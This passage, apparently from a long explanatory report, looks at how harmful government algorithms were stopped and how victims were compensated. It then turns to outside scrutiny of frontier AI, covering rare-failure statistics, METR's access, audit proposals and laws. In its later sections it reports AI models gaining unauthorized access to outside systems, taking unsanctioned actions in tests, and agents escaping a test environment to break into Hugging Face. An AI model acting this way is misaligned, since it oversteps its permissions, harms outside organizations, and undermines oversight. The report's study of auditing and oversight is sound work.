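Outcome data were least useful for stopping a system. The best data on any government score came from Broward County and Sweden, where change was minor or slow, while Dijkgraaf acted on a rough survey of lawyers. Data were more useful afterward, when they proved that DUO had discriminated and showed that Epic's new model was better than the old one. They also mattered more where customers could compare products, as with Epic's model and the face-analysis software.

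### Stops that didn't last

When one agency drops a product, others can keep using it. PredPol sold police departments software that predicted where and when crimes were likely. The Los Angeles police used it from 2009 to 2020, according to Redden and colleagues. The next year the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company," with "Data-Driven Community Policing." Geolitica said customers had helped it see that its greatest value lay in accountability and transparency rather than prediction. It still had contracts with dozens of cities, and many of those contracts became public only after people filed records requests.

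The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo reported in 2021 that the software's predictions in 38 cities fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime. The match rate was low partly because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day during the test, so most predictions were bound to be wrong. Plainfield had already dropped the product, and a police captain doubted that officers had ever used it much.

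In September 2023 *WIRED* reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired its engineers, took over its customers and began acquiring some of its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues write that SoundThinking still maintains versions of PredPol's algorithms, but SoundThinking told The Markup that it bought none of the code for predicting crime. It probably didn't need any, because it had bought HunchLab, a predictive policing rival, in 2018. In an undated announcement, SoundThinking says use of ResourceRouter, the patrol product it planned to combine with Geolitica's, has more than doubled.

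Vendors also risk little when a customer gets into trouble. After courts ruled against the home-care algorithm in Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement, and interRAI, which developed the algorithm, paid nothing.

Governments that built their own systems repeated one another's mistakes. Michigan used a program called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015 to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly accused thousands of people and left them to prove their innocence. In 2015, Australia piloted Robodebt, which shifted the burden of proof in the same way, and the UK tax authority, HMRC, did so again in 2024 and 2025. In the Netherlands, a court ruled in 2020 that a fraud detection system called SyRI violated human rights, but the student finance agency, DUO, kept scoring students for fraud risk until 2023.

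Even the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government, had a limited effect on other agencies. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority had seen "very little" change since the parliamentary inquiry. Redden and colleagues recommend that any agency planning such a system explain publicly how it will avoid the failures of earlier ones. If HMRC had first had to explain how it would avoid the failures of Robodebt, it would have had trouble justifying its "remote" rating for the risk of wrongly flagging families.

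### Why so few people got money back

All four systems that led to payments were government checks on benefits or grants. Each agency had a list of the people whose money it had taken or withheld, so it could work out whom it had harmed and roughly by how much. Broward County has no list of defendants who stayed in jail because of a score, and New York has no record of tenants whom landlords turned away on a chatbot's advice.

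Johnson and colleagues' rare examples of redress fit this pattern. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. Idaho had to restore the home-care budgets that its algorithm had cut. In both cases the authorities knew exactly who was affected and had something to replace the algorithm's decisions with.

As of early 2024, Johnson and colleagues had found no algorithm's owner that had paid compensation for anything other than financial harm. Australia and the Netherlands have since gone further, with payments for psychiatric illness and for home visits that caused the student no financial loss.

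Even governments that want to put things right find it hard to finish. Tweede Kamer records show that parents in the childcare scandal had 8,703 objections and 1,823 court appeals open at the end of 2025. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the legal limit for the whole decision is 12 weeks, or 18 with an extension. Many successful objections concerned how the agency had calculated the compensation, so paying people had created thousands of new disputes. When MPs asked how many parents had received enough help to get on with their lives, Palmen said there was no figure.

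Reporting alone won very little compensation. Robodebt's victims needed a class action and then a Royal Commission, the Dutch parents needed a parliamentary inquiry, and the students got their refunds after a court threw out DUO's evidence. HMRC paid without a lawsuit or a public inquiry, but the sum was tiny apart from the benefits it already owed.

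## Independent scrutiny of frontier AI

The welfare scores and fraud detectors in the earlier cases each did one job for one agency, while more than a billion people use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for thousands of tasks. The companies that build these models know far more about their faults than anyone else.

Frontier models are in one way easier to investigate. Lighthouse Reports needed three years to get data on the Swedish benefits model, while anyone can question a public chatbot, and users like Allan Brooks can give their transcripts to a newspaper.

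In most other ways, frontier models are harder to investigate. A company can change a model between two tests without telling anyone. The logs that would show how often a fault occurs belong to the company, and freedom-of-information laws generally don't reach private firms. Some models are never released, so outsiders can't query them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2," that it doesn't plan to release. It also disclosed an 11-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters hadn't been running on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders couldn't have found either fact by testing the public chatbot.

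### The arithmetic of rare failures

HMRC's travel check was wrong about 60 percent of the families it flagged, so a reporter could find the problem with a few phone calls. A chatbot's worst failures may happen once in 100,000 conversations, so a reporter who tries 50 prompts will almost certainly miss them.

If a chatbot fails at random in a share p of conversations, the chance that n tests in a row come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence. For small p, this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If none of Reuters's 43 later Grok prompts had produced an image, the reporters could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 percent for prompts of that kind.

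| Clean tests | Failure rate that is still plausible | Failures if a billion people each have one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 210 people in a random sample of 300,000. If the chatbot fails only with such users, then only about 210 of 300,000 clean tests could have revealed the problem, and the failure rate in that group could still be 1.4 percent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 8,000 people a week.

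A tester who knew where the failures cluster could aim the same 300,000 tests at conversations with people in crisis. That would bring the plausible number down to about six a week, but only OpenAI knows what those conversations look like.

A person also has to read the replies because, with failures this rare, an automated grader's false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures it catches, as with OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis.

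Retesting is even harder. If a company says an update has cut a failure rate from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 2.4 million tests of each version to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a difference that size. The company may also have withdrawn the old version. The Grok retest worked well because the safeguards failed two times out of three, so it is a poor guide to what reporters can do about rare faults.

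Even AI companies, which can search their own logs, miss incidents. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for outside evaluators. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

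Outside scrutiny helped reveal the fourth incident before the outsiders had seen the material, much as Reuters's questions led Meta to reread its rulebook. But a failure rate depends heavily on the test. In a different cybersecurity test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, nearly 10,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first scan.

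### METR and its terms of access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the most access of any examiner. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. Most of its funding comes from donations. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free use of their models.

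The terms of independent testing have changed a great deal. METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and later insisted, in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, that nobody should call those tests audits. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see the models' written reasoning. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of the terms, under which the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control.

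| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | The models | Everything |
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning, non-public evidence | The non-public evidence |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | The whole review, though it held back nothing |
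| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, interviews with staff | Any non-public information, and it held back most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but judged that the report's evidence didn't establish that the risk was so low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no."

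The October review concerned misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that it was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They called their review "relatively lightweight," since they had worked only from the internal report. They disclosed that they had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, whereas Australia's Ombudsman did not disclose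 that officials had helped write his findings on Robodebt.

The November assessment shows more clearly what readers of the public version miss. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The company's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

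Most of the METR team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can't easily check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up too. That is a better reason than the Swedish agency had for hiding error rates for men and women, but in both cases the organization under scrutiny decides which facts its critics may use.

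On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have hastened the statement, but Anthropic had the same numbers before METR did.

In October Anthropic had also given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access much like its own staff's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for such evaluators, for example that they shouldn't own shares in the company. It also names SecureBio and the consultancy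 Accenture as evaluators.

The blogger SE Gyges had called the plan worthless a month earlier. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to step aside from an audit. His point about authority is stronger. METR's reviews so far suggest that reviewers with such ties can still write unwelcome things. But six people with no power to order anything are closer to the Swedish supervisory body, whose finding of unequal treatment the benefits agency rejected, than to a minister like Dijkgraaf.

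Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so auditors have no standard to check against. In her view, the evidence itself therefore has to be public so that researchers can argue about it. ProPublica's data error supports her argument, since it was found only because the reporters had posted their files.

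### Other outside testers

Government institutes can test models with their safeguards off, which reporters can't. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 this way, with internet access, when the model took the unsanctioned actions. These affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed the incident itself and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. It works by agreement with the companies, so a company that disliked its findings could presumably cooperate less.

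After a serious incident, the AI company involved may set the terms of the investigation. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

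Academics and newsrooms mostly have to test the public product under its terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, as a good test does. The company can close the tester's account or sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the next year, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The group went on to count images generated by Grok, but a freelance reporter without lawyers might not have continued after being sued.

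### Proposals for wider access

The simplest remedy is a legal safe harbor, a binding promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want it to protect only testers who follow established practices, so that it doesn't become an excuse for causing harm. The main objection concerns security. A researcher probing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack types the same words as a criminal, and the company can't tell from the prompt which of them wrote it. Registering researchers in advance would help, but a company that runs the register can turn away critics it dislikes. Reuters's nine reporters asked for pictures of one another, with everyone's knowledge, and needed no dangerous information. The promise could safely cover tests like theirs without registration.

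Shared flaw reporting borrows from software security, where researchers report a bug to the maker, wait for a fix and then publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard report forms for AI flaws, company programs that accept them under a safe harbor, and a coordinating center that passes each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. The coordinating center is the most useful part, since a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others. Companies would have to pay people to sort through the reports, many of them worthless, and attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. Sharing reports also wouldn't force anyone to act on them. New York City left its chatbot running for 22 months after news coverage revealed its errors.

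Neither idea would cover a model that stays inside the laboratory. To check such models, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to models, training records, staff and internal decisions. They rank audits on four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach the first level, and they want leading developers to move soon to the second, where auditors would rely less on what the company tells them. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The risks they propose auditing include self-harm and addiction to AI, so such an audit could cover the harm that Adam Raine's parents alleged. Many of the co-authors work at organizations, including METR, that would carry out these audits or already do similar work. They therefore have an interest in the idea, but they also know its difficulties first-hand.

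Companies cite trade secrets and security as reasons not to give outside auditors inside access. Both concerns are real, and an auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed.

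Goyal and colleagues tested how much inside access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, how many queries they could make, and how much of the audited model's internals they could access. For measuring a fairness gap (the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups), more queries and a larger auditor helped more than inside access. But inside access was decisive for catching a developer who reported a model's answer to a different question in place of the real one. For detecting lies by four large language models, data from one internal layer gave most of the benefit of inside access.

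A reporter checking a score for bias could therefore accept generous outside access without seeing the company's trade secrets, but someone checking whether the company is cheating on the test can't rely on outside access alone. The fairness and cheating experiments used tiny models, with only five inputs in the fairness one, so the exact amount of outside access needed to replace inside access won't be the same for a frontier model.

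The hardest objection is capture. An auditor paid by the company has reason to please it, while one paid by donors may have only six people to watch a company the size of Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditor and company, and a body that audits the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the more modest point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests may be the best protection against capture, because a second auditor can use them to show that the first was too lenient. They also address the problem of findings going out of date, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can mislead within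 days or weeks if the system changes.

### What the law gives outsiders

In earlier cases, correcting an algorithm required evidence, a person or body with the power to order a halt to its use, and sometimes a retest. Redress also required a list of the people harmed. As of December 2026, no law on frontier AI provided all four.

| Law | Evidence for outsiders | Power to order a stop | Retest | Redress |
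|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Some, for evaluators | Yes | The Commission can test models | None of its own |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platform data, for approved researchers | Yes, backed by large fines | Researchers can ask for newer data | Users can sue under national law |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans; incident reports stay secret | No, fines only | No | No |
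| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety plans | No, fines only | No | No |
| Bills before the US Congress | Government evaluations | Yes | Possible | In one bill |

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, demand changes, and have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. The act's code of practice makes companies responsible for assessing the largest risks and generally expects them to bring in outside evaluators. Companies that sign the code also promise not to retaliate against approved evaluators who follow basic rules, which gives those evaluators a small safe harbor. Signing is voluntary, and when the code came out in July 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The act also probably doesn't cover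 a model that a company uses only in-house, and the Commission has been slow to enforce the law it already had, as in the Grok case against X.

That older law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data on risks to the public. A newsroom usually can't qualify for the non-public data on its own, because applicants must be affiliated with a research organization. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the duty applies to platforms, so the data can show how Grok's images spread on X, not how often the private chatbot still makes them.

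California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these incidents so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so reporters can't get them through records requests, which exposed the COMPAS disparity and much else in these cases. New York's law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

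SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the gravest risks if they report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not protect an employee who gives a reporter a document like Meta's chatbot rules. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general labor law. EU whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and they protect people who go to the press in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

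Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three stronger proposals from members of Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward what the cases suggest is missing, since it would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

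Laws that weren't written for frontier AI may provide redress sooner. The Dutch order against Grok didn't rely on any of the new statutes, and Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law. From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by a newly marketed AI system can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The rules cover recognized psychological harm and let courts order the company to hand over evidence. The claimant still has to know that the system harmed her and have saved the conversation.
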